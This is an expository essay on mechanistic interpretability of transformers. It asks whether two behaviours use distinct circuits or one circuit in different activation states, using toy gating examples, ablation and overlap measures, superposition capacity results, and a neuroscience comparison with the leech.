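# Distinct circuits or one circuit in different activation states: is the distinction well posed for transformers?

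## What a circuit is and what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the numbers inside a trained neural network to work out how it computes its outputs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and much of it describes circuits, which are small parts of a network that each account for some behaviour. Researchers who compare two behaviours have to say whether the network uses two circuits or one circuit in two different states. They use both descriptions, sometimes for fairly similar findings, and it is not obvious that the two descriptions mean different things.

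Many language models complete "44 + 22 =" correctly but get "forty-four plus twenty-two equals" wrong. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,000 such problems and found a median accuracy of 87.4% in digits and 36.4% in English words. These models may have one mechanism for adding numerals and a separate, worse one for adding number words. Or they may have a single adding mechanism that number words put into a bad state, for instance because the earlier layers only sometimes turn "forty-four" into the internal form that "44" gets.

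One mechanism and two would give different experimental results. If there are two, someone could damage the one for numerals without changing performance on words. If there is one, the damage should hurt both. With one mechanism, it should also be possible to correct a failed run on words by copying in the internal values that the digits produce, at the point where the adding starts. With two, this might not work, because the mechanism for words may use values in a different form.

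So far this looks like an ordinary empirical question. It gets harder once somebody has to say which parts of the network count as "the mechanism", and how much may change before it counts as another one. (For arithmetic the evidence is itself mixed: *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a compact core of neurons common to symbols, code and word problems, with more format-specific neurons around it.)

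### Weights, activations and components

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every prompt afterward. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from a particular prompt using those weights. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, likens the weights to a compiled computer program, and the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the comparison by likening the activations to the program's state. An activation state is the set of values that a model's internal units and attention weights have on one input, with the weights fixed. Despite their name, attention weights are part of this state, because the network computes them afresh for each prompt.

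A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector (a list of numbers) along for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads the stream and adds something to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

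where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part of that layer has made its addition. Because each layer only adds, the final vector is a sum: the token's starting vector plus the output of every component along the way. This is what makes it possible to take one term out and see what happens, although the later terms will then shift too, since later components read a stream that has changed.

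The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes each head by two separate matrices. The QK matrix determines which positions the head reads from. It compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at the positions up to and including it, and the resulting scores, normalised to sum to one, are the attention weights. The OV matrix determines what the head writes into the stream from the positions it reads. One head with one set of weights can therefore read from "Mary" in one prompt and from "John" in the next, and copy that name.

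The other part of each layer is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a nonlinear function, which in the simplest version turns negative values into zero. The neuron then adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. If the result is zero, the neuron adds nothing on that input, though its weights are still there.

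"Component" here means an attention head, an MLP block or a single MLP neuron. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model used in much circuit research, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

### A circuit for finding the recipient

A model can be drawn as a graph, with its components as points and the connections between them as arrows. A circuit is a subset of these components and connections that accounts for the model's behaviour on a given set of inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, observe that a "task" in this field is a human concept without a formal specification, and that in practice a dataset stands in for it. The circuit may therefore change when the dataset changes.

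The best-known example comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Over 100,000 prompts, it ranked the recipient above the giver 99.3% of the time. The circuit they describe has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, and others use that information to steer attention away from the repeated name, so that the heads near the output copy the other name.

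IOI prompts come in two word orders. In ABBA prompts the recipient's name comes first, as in the sentence above. In BABA prompts it comes second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The letters give the order of the names, with A for the recipient and B for the giver, and the final A is the missing answer. Wang and colleagues put both orders into one dataset and described one circuit. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) used a separate dataset for each order, because its method lines prompts up by position and the first two names are swapped between the orders.

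### Removing parts and swapping values

Ablating a component means removing its contribution while the rest of the model keeps running. The crudest way is to set its output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a constant offset. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built from the same template but with three unrelated names. This average preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the presence of a name at a given position, but removes information about which name it is.

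A researcher can also insert the value that the component takes on one other input. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) prefer this method in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, arguing that zeros, and to a lesser degree averages, can put the network into conditions that never occur in normal use. Performance may then drop because the value is unusual, whether or not the component was doing anything important.

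Patching means replacing an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on another input. It can remove information, which makes it a form of ablation. It can also add information, as in the imagined repair of the number-word problem, to test whether the receiving run can use what the other run computed.

Neither tool is fully reliable. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the main name-copying heads at once, their measure of performance fell by only 5%, because other heads that had previously contributed little took over the copying. A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the ablated part was not contributing.

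### Faithfulness, overlap and transfer

To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's performance remains. Let $m$ be the full model's score on the task, $m_C$ the score when only circuit $C$ is intact, and $m_\varnothing$ the score when nothing is. Hanna and colleagues define faithfulness as

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}.$$

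The usual score for IOI is the logit of the recipient's name minus the logit of the giver's, where a logit is the raw score a model gives to a candidate next token. GPT-2 small averages 3.56, and the circuit scores 0.46 less, or 3.10. Wang and colleagues divided 3.10 by 3.56 and reported 87%, which amounts to taking $m_\varnothing$ as zero. Suppose, for illustration, that the fully ablated model scored 0.56 instead. The same circuit's faithfulness would then be (3.10 − 0.56) / (3.56 − 0.56) = 2.54 / 3.00, or about 85%.

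Faithfulness is a share of performance, but it can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It exceeds 1 when the circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if the circuit omits parts that make the right answer less likely. It drops below 0 when the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

Overlap compares two circuits part by part. It is the number of parts they share divided by the number found in either, a quantity also known as the Jaccard index:

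$$J(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|}.$$

If one circuit has 30 connections, the other has 20, and they share 10, then together they contain 40 different connections and their overlap is 10 / 40 = 0.25. Differences in size lower this measure. If a circuit of 20 connections lies wholly inside one of 100, the overlap is only 0.20.

Low overlap values also need to be compared with chance. Circuits are small, generally no more than 5% of a model, and two random sets of connections of that size would overlap by about 0.026. The median overlap of 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found between ten language tasks is therefore several times what chance would give. The comparison makes sense only within a single model, where the parts keep the same labels from prompt to prompt. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that the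 numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the third head in one model has no natural counterpart in another.

Transfer is a circuit's faithfulness on a different set of inputs from the one it was found on. Rai and colleagues found a circuit for addition in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and ends with a question about one of the boxes. The circuit for entity binding scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Unlike overlap, transfer depends on direction, since one circuit may work on the other's inputs while the reverse fails.

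### Two answers that are too easy

Given these definitions, the two quick ways to decide whether the digits and the number words use one circuit or two give contradictory answers, and neither is very useful.

On the first, the weights never change between inputs, so everything the model does is one circuit in different states. This is true if the circuit is the whole network, and no experiment could count against it, because the whole network is perfectly faithful on every task. The definition of a circuit excludes this answer only if it requires circuits to be small, which is hard to enforce. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops that requirement because finding the smallest circuit is computationally intractable. As a result, a circuit always exists trivially under its definition and is not unique, since adding a variable that contributes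 nothing to the output gives a different circuit that is exactly as faithful.

The opposite answer is that every prompt has its own circuit, because the activations differ on every prompt. Some current definitions lean this way. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), both the parts of a circuit and the connections between them may depend on the input. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, then sorts these circuits into clusters, which requires treating some differences as minor. But someone who counts every difference must say that the model uses one circuit for a prompt in which Mary goes to the store with John and another for a prompt in which she goes with Paul, a claim that is as hard to refute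 as its opposite.

Barez and colleagues distinguish using a dataset to find the circuit behind a capability from tracing how the model handles a single query. Averaging over a dataset hides differences between its prompts, but from a trace of one prompt we can't tell which details would recur on the next.

A useful definition of a circuit has to fall somewhere between the whole network and a new circuit for every prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) proposes two requirements that exclude these extremes. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks have noticeably different circuits. The whole network is perfectly consistent but not at all specific, while a new circuit for every prompt isn't consistent. ABBA and BABA prompts are a good test for definitions between the extremes, because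 the requirements don't specify in advance whether the two prompt types are examples of one task or two separate tasks.

### What "well posed" means

The question "two circuits or one?" is well posed if the two answers imply different results for some experiment and if the choice between them does not depend on arbitrary decisions. The damage and repair experiments for the arithmetic case show how the question might meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet than one might expect.

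Cut-offs are the most obvious problem. Circuit-finding methods usually rank the parts of a model by importance and add them until faithfulness reaches a chosen level, 85% in the work of Hanna and colleagues. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads on IOI, in GPT-2 small and in five models of the same design that differ only in random seed. At one threshold, each of those five models needed two heads. At a threshold of 0.95, some needed two and some three. In one language model, the number at 0.95 went from two to three and back over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. If circuits were identified by their size, this would count as a new circuit appearing and then disappearing, although a score had only crossed the threshold twice.

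A leading method also returns noticeably different circuits when researchers draw a new batch of prompts from the same source, a finding discussed in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026). So a difference between the ABBA and BABA circuits means little unless it exceeds the difference between two circuits found from separate batches of ABBA prompts. Rai and colleagues take a similar precaution with transfer, counting a failure only when the shortfall is larger than the noise they estimate by resampling their test prompts.

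Whether two circuits count as distinct can also depend on notation. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two different parts, which is sensible for tracing a single prompt but can mislead when comparing prompts. "Mary" is the second word in the ABBA sentence and the fourth in the BABA sentence, so a neuron that responds to the name would count as a different part in each. The two circuits would then differ even if the model did exactly the same thing to the name in both. Researchers disagree about whether the choice of unit (heads, neurons or something finer) is arbitrary in the same way.

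There is no agreed procedure for deciding whether two circuits are distinct. Wu and colleagues say that the field lacks a principled way to tell which prompt templates engage the same circuit, though they read the differences they find as a sign that different templates activate distinct circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons did not test whether structural differences between circuits make any functional difference, and proposes also testing transfer between conditions. If those who count several circuits and those who count one expect different results from that test, an experiment can settle their disagreement. If they expect the same results, they disagree only about what to call a circuit.

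## How attention, gating and superposition allow both descriptions

A network with a single hidden neuron is enough to start the argument. It takes two positive numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the larger:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad \text{output} = b + h.$$

The ReLU function turns negative values into zero. On the input (5, 2), the difference is 5 − 2 = 3, so the neuron gives h = 3 and the output is 2 + 3 = 5. On (2, 5), the difference is 2 − 5 = −3, so h = 0 and the output is 5 + 0 = 5.

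The weights are the same in both runs, but the network in effect performs a different operation in each. It outputs $b + (a - b) = a$ when $a$ is larger, and $b$ when $b$ is larger. One could say that the network has one circuit for copying $a$ and another for copying $b$, or that it has a single circuit that compares them. This is an example of gating, where one quantity in a network controls whether, or how strongly, another passes through.

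### Experiments on the small network

Someone who tests this network by setting h to zero will probably conclude that it has two circuits. The output for (5, 2) drops to 2, which is wrong, while the output for (2, 5) stays at 5. By the logic of the damage experiment for arithmetic, the first answer depends on the neuron and the second doesn't.

But on the second input h was already zero, so the ablation replaced a value with itself. Patching h = 3 from the first run into the second raises the output from 5 to 8, so the output depends on h there too. If we cut the connection from $b$ to h, the neuron computes ReLU(2) = 2 on (2, 5), and the output becomes 7. The original answer was right only because $b$ kept h at zero, so a neuron that outputs zero can be part of how a network gets its answer.

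| Intervention | Output on (5, 2) | Output on (2, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Set h to 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Set h to its average, 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Take h from the other input | 2 | 8 |
| Cut $a$ → h | 2 | 5 |
| Cut $b$ → h | 7 | 7 |
| Cut $b$ → output | 3 | 0 |
| Cut $b$ → h and $b$ → output | 5 | 2 |

The choice between zero and mean ablation changes the conclusion here. The neuron matters for one input under zero ablation, but for both under mean ablation, which Wang and colleagues preferred for IOI.

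The overlap between the two circuits is also unsettled, because it depends on how researchers find them. The network has four connections: $a$ → h, $b$ → h, h → output and $b$ → output. A researcher who cuts them one at a time finds that (5, 2) needs all four and (2, 5) needs only the two that start from $b$, for an overlap of 2 / 4 = 0.5. Another researcher might look for the smallest set of connections that still gives the right answer. For (5, 2), $a$ → h and h → output are enough, since without $b$ the neuron passes the 5 along unchanged. For (2, 5), $b$ → output alone is enough. These two circuits have an overlap of 0, and neither transfers, because each returns 2 on the other's input. A third researcher, who pools both inputs in one dataset, finds a single circuit, because only the full set of four connections gets both answers right.

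The two smallest circuits reproduce the output perfectly, but neither compares anything. Copying $a$ gives the larger number only if someone has already selected the inputs where $a$ is larger. So these circuits describe reasonably well where each answer came from, but they are a poor explanation of how the network picks the larger number.

### From one neuron to an MLP block

The same thing happens in a whole layer of neurons. As Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, point out, a ReLU neuron's activity is a linear function multiplied by a switch: $\max(0, wx) = \mathrm{step}(wx)\,wx$, where the step function is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise. Leaving out constant offsets, an MLP block with ReLU neurons therefore computes

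$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\, D(x)\, W_{\text{in}}\, x.$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the weight matrices into and out of the neurons. The mask $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 1 for neurons that are on and 0 for neurons that are off. The input determines the mask, and for a fixed mask the block is a linear map.

In the small network there is also a direct connection from $b$ to the output, which plays the part of the residual stream. Including it, the effective map on (5, 2) is

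$$[\,0 \;\; 1\,] + 1 \cdot [\,1 \;\; {-1}\,] = [\,1 \;\; 0\,],$$

or "copy $a$". On (2, 5) the mask is 0, the second term vanishes, and what remains is [0 1], or "copy $b$". People who say "one circuit" are talking about the fixed matrices, and people who say "two" are talking about the products.

Counting the products soon becomes impractical, though, because a layer of 100 neurons has up to $2^{100}$ masks, about $10^{30}$, and almost every prompt could have its own. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) suggest a way around this in *Make Haste Slowly*. They show that for any ReLU network, some gated linear network (linear pathways plus explicit switches) gives the same output throughout training. They look for the fewest switching patterns that still match, because copying each neuron's switch would also match but explain nothing.

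One of their examples has four data points in an exclusive-or arrangement, which no linear rule can sort into its two classes, plus an extra input that separates the classes by a margin of 2Δ. A gated network can solve this with two pathways, one for each class, or with four, one for each data point. The two designs learn at different speeds, and a ReLU network with 128 hidden neurons closely follows whichever is faster. It learns like the two-pathway design when Δ is above √(2/3), or about 0.82, and like the four-pathway design when Δ is below that. Whether the network has two pathways or four therefore has an answer here, but the answer comes from the learning curve and the masks alone wouldn't reveal it.

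The pathways need not correspond to the tasks a researcher has in mind. Jarvis and colleagues also trained a network to list an object's properties in three contexts, where some properties were common to all contexts and others were specific to one. The matching gated network, which they prove is unique for this task, has context-specific pathways that are each on in two of the three contexts. Each of these pathways also produces outputs for all three contexts, including errors that other pathways cancel. The network is highly structured, but no part of it is "the circuit for context 1". Adding contexts or hidden layers increased the reuse of neurons.

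A network's behavior on new inputs can also reveal sharing. Saxe and colleagues built a network with seven input domains and seven output domains, joined by a middle layer that is always on. The 49 routes through it could count as 49 circuits. They trained each input domain with only four output domains, so 21 routes got no training, yet the network still gave the right outputs on them. A shared middle layer explains this easily, but it is hard to see how 49 separate circuits could do it. The gates were set by hand, so the result doesn't show whether a network would learn this routing itself.

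In current language models the switches are mostly not sharp. A common design for the MLP block is

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{up}}\,x\big),$$

where $g$ is a smooth function and $\odot$ means multiplying unit by unit. One set of weights computes the gate and another computes what passes through it. To see what smoothness does, replace the step in the small network with the sigmoid function, which rises gradually from 0 to 1. The output becomes $ma + (1-m)b$, with $m = \mathrm{sigmoid}(a-b)$. On (5, 2), m is 0.95 and the network mostly copies $a$. On (2, 5), m is 0.05 and it mostly copies $b$. On (3.1, 3), m is 0.52, and the output is a nearly even blend of the two.

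A smooth gate changes the effective map gradually, so there is no exact boundary between activation states as there is with ReLU. The maps at the two extremes can still differ, but a researcher who counts them as two circuits has to choose a threshold between them and justify it.

### Attention as a route that changes

An attention head does its switching over token positions. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on reverse-engineering transformers, writes a head's output at position $i$ in a form equivalent to

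$$\mathrm{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}(x)\; W_{OV}\, x_j.$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, which depends on the prompt, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed OV matrix. Suppose that "Mary" is the vector (1, 0), "John" is (0, 1), and $W_{OV}$ doubles its input. With attention weights of 0.9 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", the head writes (1.8, 0.2). With the weights reversed, it writes (0.2, 1.8), so it now copies mainly "John" instead of "Mary", using the same matrix.

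The article describes a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. If the model has only attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. As with the masked MLP, each prompt has its own linear map, and all the maps come from one set of learned weights.

For attention, much depends on how the circuit is drawn. Take a head that copies the recipient's name at the end of an IOI sentence. In a graph whose points are components, ABBA and BABA prompts both use the connections from the input to the head and from the head to the output, so the overlap is 1. In a graph whose points are components at particular positions, the ABBA prompt uses position 2 → head and the BABA prompt uses position 4 → head. They share only head → output, and the overlap is 1/3. (Whether a real head also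 receives different signals in the two word orders is a further question.)

Even the overlap of 1/3 depends on leaving out the connections that determine the attention weights. These weights sum to one, so raising the score of one position lowers the weights of the others. Suppose the score for "Mary" is 2.2 and the score for "John" is 0, which gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Patching in a value that raises the score for "John" to 2.2 makes both weights 0.5. The lower score therefore affects the head's output, much as $b$ affected the output by keeping h at zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* gives a head separate connections for the content it copies from a position, for the key that helps determine that position's score, and for the query at the head's own position. If the ABBA and BABA circuits each include both keys, the query and the output, and differ only in where the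 content comes from, they share four of six connections, an overlap of 0.67.

There is good evidence that positions carry information. The same paper ranked the connections in GPT-2 small by their importance for IOI in two ways, one of which let positive and negative effects at different positions cancel. The top 1% of connections differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings that used one method on different subsets of the data. On a task in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, circuits that distinguish positions were about as faithful as circuits that don't, but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

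Still, counting circuits by raw position would be odd. Adding a word at the start of a sentence shifts every later position, and few people would say that this gives the model a new circuit. The paper instead labels stretches of text by their role, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. If we label by role, the name-copying head reads from the recipient in both IOI word orders, and the overlap for the simple two-connection circuit returns to 1, although the paper itself treats the two orders separately. Roles seem a better unit than positions, but a person or a language model has to choose them, and labelling the first name "first name" instead of "recipient" would lead to the conclusion that the two orders use different circuits.

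Some evidence of sharing doesn't depend on how researchers draw the circuit graph. In one-layer models, the Transformer Circuits Thread article found heads that help complete phrases such as "keep … in mind". One part of the head makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and another part makes "keep" raise the probability of "mind" and "bay". A single head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Such mistakes turned up frequently, and we wouldn't expect them if each phrase had its own circuit.

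### Weights that serve two inputs at once

Gating and attention change something between one input and the next. Two inputs can also use the same weights in the same way and still end up in different places. Take

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends (1, 1) to (2, 0) and (1, −1) to (0, 2), using all four weights both times. For instance, the first unit is zero on the second input because its two contributions, 1 and −1, cancel. Removing the top left weight changes both results, to (1, 0) and (−1, 2), and removing any of the other three also changes both. Setting the first unit to zero instead removes the first result and leaves the second unchanged. So a researcher who ablates weights will find one circuit, while one who ablates units will find two.

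The weight sharing in this example depends on the choice of axes, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain. The two inputs are at right angles, so a 45-degree change of axes can turn them into (√2, 0) and (0, √2), and the matrix into one with √2 in two entries and zeros in the other two. Each input then has its own weight, although the computation has not changed.

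Such a change of axes is allowed in only some parts of the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the residual stream has no special axes, because one can transform it and undo the transformation in the weights that read from it, leaving an identical model. Neurons do have special axes, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For weights that read from the residual stream, whether two inputs use the same weights therefore depends on the choice of axes.

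Superposition proper is the storage of more features or computations than there are neurons, a kind of sharing that no rotation of the activation space removes. A feature is a direction in that space taken to represent one property of the input, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Shi and colleagues give about the smallest possible case, two features stored in one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. If only the first is present, h is 1 and ReLU(h) recovers it. If only the second is present, h is −1 and ReLU(−h) recovers it. If both are present, h is 0, the same as when neither is. If each feature is present in one input out of 20, independently of the other, both are present in one input out of 400 on average, which may be an acceptable error rate for saving a neuron.

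Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks are, in effect, noisy simulations of much larger and sparser ones. If this is right, two computations can run on the same neurons in the real network even though they are separate circuits with no parts in common in the imagined larger one. That would explain why people disagree about whether to count one circuit or two.

### How many computations can share neurons

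The size of the simulated network is limited, because computing with features takes far more resources than storing them. The standard test problem is to compute, for every pair in a list of on-off features, whether both are on. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With this method, a thousand features need 499,500 neurons.

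Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that far fewer neurons are enough if only a few features are on at once. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and responds when at least two of them are on. Averaging all the neurons that read both A and B shows whether both are on. Suppose there are ten such neurons, each reading A, B and a different third feature. If only A and B are on, all ten output 1, so the average is 1. If only A and C are on, only the neuron that reads A, B and C responds, and the average is 0.1 when it should be 0. This error shrinks with more neurons but grows with more active features, and with enough of them the averages would be of little use.

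In this construction, no neuron serves only one pair. The neuron that reads A, B and C, for example, serves three. But if ten neurons also read both A and C, the circuits for A-and-B and A-and-C share one neuron out of 19, an overlap of about 0.05. By that measure they are plainly two circuits. Ablating any one neuron would slightly damage each computation it serves, so a researcher who ablates neurons one at a time might find no clear circuit for either pair.

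In the proof, the number of neurons grows more slowly than any power of the number of features if the features arrive on separate inputs. If they arrive already in superposition, it grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. Both results describe very large networks. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, one factor in the first bound is already about 25 billion.

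*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) also shows an upper limit. For a broad class of problems, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2 / \log n$ features, although they can store a number exponential in $n$. This is because an architecture that can compute any list of $m'$ outputs, depending on its weights, needs enough weights to specify which list, and this takes about $m' \log m'$ bits. A fixed number of layers with $n$ neurons each has only on the order of $n^2$ weights. Ignoring constants, 1,000 neurons could compute at most around 100,000 features. The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to handle every list. A network built for one particular list can use fewer neurons, so the result doesn't contradict Hänni and colleagues.

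*Circuits in Superposition 2* asks the question for whole circuits of several layers. If each small circuit is $d$ neurons wide, the large network is $D$ neurons wide, and at most $z$ circuits are active at a time, the estimated maximum is about

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000 and d = 4 this comes to 62,500 circuits if one is active at a time, and 2,500 if five are.

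Sparse use matters this much because a circuit's weights remain when the circuit is off. An active circuit's signal leaks into neurons that it shares with inactive circuits. In the next layer, the inactive circuits' weights act on the leaked signal and pass some of it back to the active circuit as noise. To prevent this, an inactive circuit has to stay at exactly zero despite small disturbances, which the flat part of ReLU makes possible. Each circuit should also use only a small share of the neurons, because a neuron that lets a signal through also lets noise through. The inactive circuits' zeros help produce the right answer, as neuron h's zero did on (2, 5).

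In practice, capacity seems to fall far short of the limit. *Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework with hand-set weights, using circuits that rotate a two-dimensional vector when an on-off indicator is on and return zero when it is off. With 1,000 neurons per layer and circuits four neurons wide, noise made it hard to fit even about 500 circuits, compared with the 250 that would fit without sharing neurons.

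*Ping Pong Computation in Superposition* describes an arrangement that does better when exactly one circuit is active. It divides each layer into blocks of $d$ neurons. A code in the input selects two blocks, and the computation alternates between them while a large negative input silences the rest. Every pair of blocks has its own weights, so $D^2/d^2$ circuits fit without error, though the network needs two extra layers and must be somewhat wider. A version of this ran 16,384 circuits of width 8 on 1,024 neurons, plus 256 for the code. Apart from the weights that handle the code, each circuit has its own weights, but every neuron is part of many circuits. In the two-by-two matrix, the weights were shared and the units were separate. Whether circuits are "physically separate" therefore depends on whether the term refers to weights or neurons.

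Trained networks don't always resemble the constructions. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* reports that a small network trained on the pairwise problem found a dense solution, in which every neuron is useful for every output. An overlap score over neurons would then be 1 for any two outputs, even though the outputs are different functions. The reason may be that the network had only one layer, so it had no noise carried over from earlier layers to suppress. One contributor to *Circuits in Superposition 2* also got dense connections in one-layer toy models, but sparse ones after adding noise to the inputs. These experiments were preliminary, but they fit the theory.

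Sharing can also be sparse and still affect what the network does. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 neurons that learned to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When researchers moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tried. With ordinary squared error as the training objective, however, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest.

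Computations that share a representation also tend to fail together. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how wide a vector must be for separate readout neurons to recover all the pairwise results from it. When the features far outnumber the active ones, the required width is between 2 and 16 times $k \log m$, for $m$ features of which $k$ are active, depending on how the neurons' thresholds are set and what counts as success. Keeping the average number of errors near zero takes more width than getting every result right almost every time, because the readouts use the same stored features and one unlucky case can produce many errors at once. Researchers could look for such joint failures in real models as a sign of sharing, much like "keep … in bay".

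Being able to read two results from a network is weaker evidence. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights makes all the pairwise results readable, even though no later layer uses them.

We don't know how much of this real language models do. One contributor to *Rotations in Superposition* doubts that any real model comes close to one circuit per weight, based on early attempts to split the weights of models like GPT-2 small into parts. The post suggests that much of the computation that looks separate may not be. For example, a model that has learned both that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris could use the same neurons for both, since the answer is the same. The two facts would then be entries in a single lookup for everything whose answer is "Paris".

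## The view that circuits are fixed in the weights and inputs only activate them

A transformer's weights don't change after training, so any structure in them exists before a prompt arrives. One common view is that circuits are part of that structure. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) hold that circuits are stable structures in the weights and that the model does not construct them anew for each input. They say, for example, that the same components find the recipient whether the names are Mary and John or Alice and Bob, and that the same components recall capitals whether the question is about France or Germany.

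On this view, the weights contain many circuits, each a limited set of components, and the prompt determines which of them become active. This differs from the trivial claim that the whole network is one circuit. Under the matching test, two prompts use one circuit if largely the same components perform the computation for both, and two circuits if the components are largely different.

A practical argument for this view is that if a model handled each task differently, a complete collection of circuits would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Knowing a circuit is useful because it should also explain the model's behavior on untested prompts, which it can do only if it stays the same across prompts.

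If the circuit for recalling capitals is fixed in the weights, then giving the model only the word "Paris" should engage the components that would produce "Paris" as an answer. Saurez and colleagues test this by running "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately and taking the difference between the results. They then rank components by how closely each one's output aligns with that difference on prompts that call for one answer or the other. On three tasks and four models, the resulting circuits were nearly as faithful as those from a leading method. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the gap from perfect faithfulness across circuit sizes was 0.06, compared with 0.03 for the leading method.

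This fits the view but does little to confirm it. The researchers themselves say that any component that helps to separate two answers has to write along the direction that separates them. That would be true even if the model used different components for different kinds of prompt. The researchers assume that circuits are stable, and comparing circuits between tasks gives better evidence that they are.

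*The Transformer Paradigm (2026)* describes the same architecture in nearly the opposite way. It separates transformations whose parameters are fixed by training from "dynamic" ones, whose parameters the model constructs from the current input. An attention head's matrices are fixed, but the attention pattern they produce for a prompt defines a dynamic transformation. Someone who reserved the word "circuit" for dynamic transformations would say that the model constructs new circuits for each input. Both sides can agree on every fact about the network, so this part of the disagreement looks verbal. The claim about shared components, however, could turn out to be false.

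### Swimming and crawling in the leech

Biologists asked a similar question about nervous systems much earlier. The medicinal leech swims and crawls, and networks of neurons called central pattern generators produce both rhythms. In *Imaging Dedicated and Multifunctional Neural Circuits Generating Distinct Behaviors*, Briggman and Kristan (2006) asked whether the neurons in these networks are dedicated to one behaviour or multifunctional. They used a voltage-sensitive dye to record from about 80% of the roughly 400 neurons in a ganglion, the cluster of nerve cells that serves one body segment. They elicited both behaviours in the same preparation, so they could follow the same cells through each.

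In the study, 188 cells were active with crawling and 90 with swimming. These counts include 84 cells active with both, which leaves 104 active only with crawling and 6 only with swimming. The swimming network lies almost entirely inside a larger crawling network, since 93% of the swimming cells also took part in crawling, while only 45% of the crawling cells took part in swimming. The overlap of 84 / 194, or 0.43, suggests moderate similarity but doesn't show this asymmetry. Asking whether there is one circuit or two is slightly crude for the same reason, because neither answer describes a small network mostly contained in a larger one.

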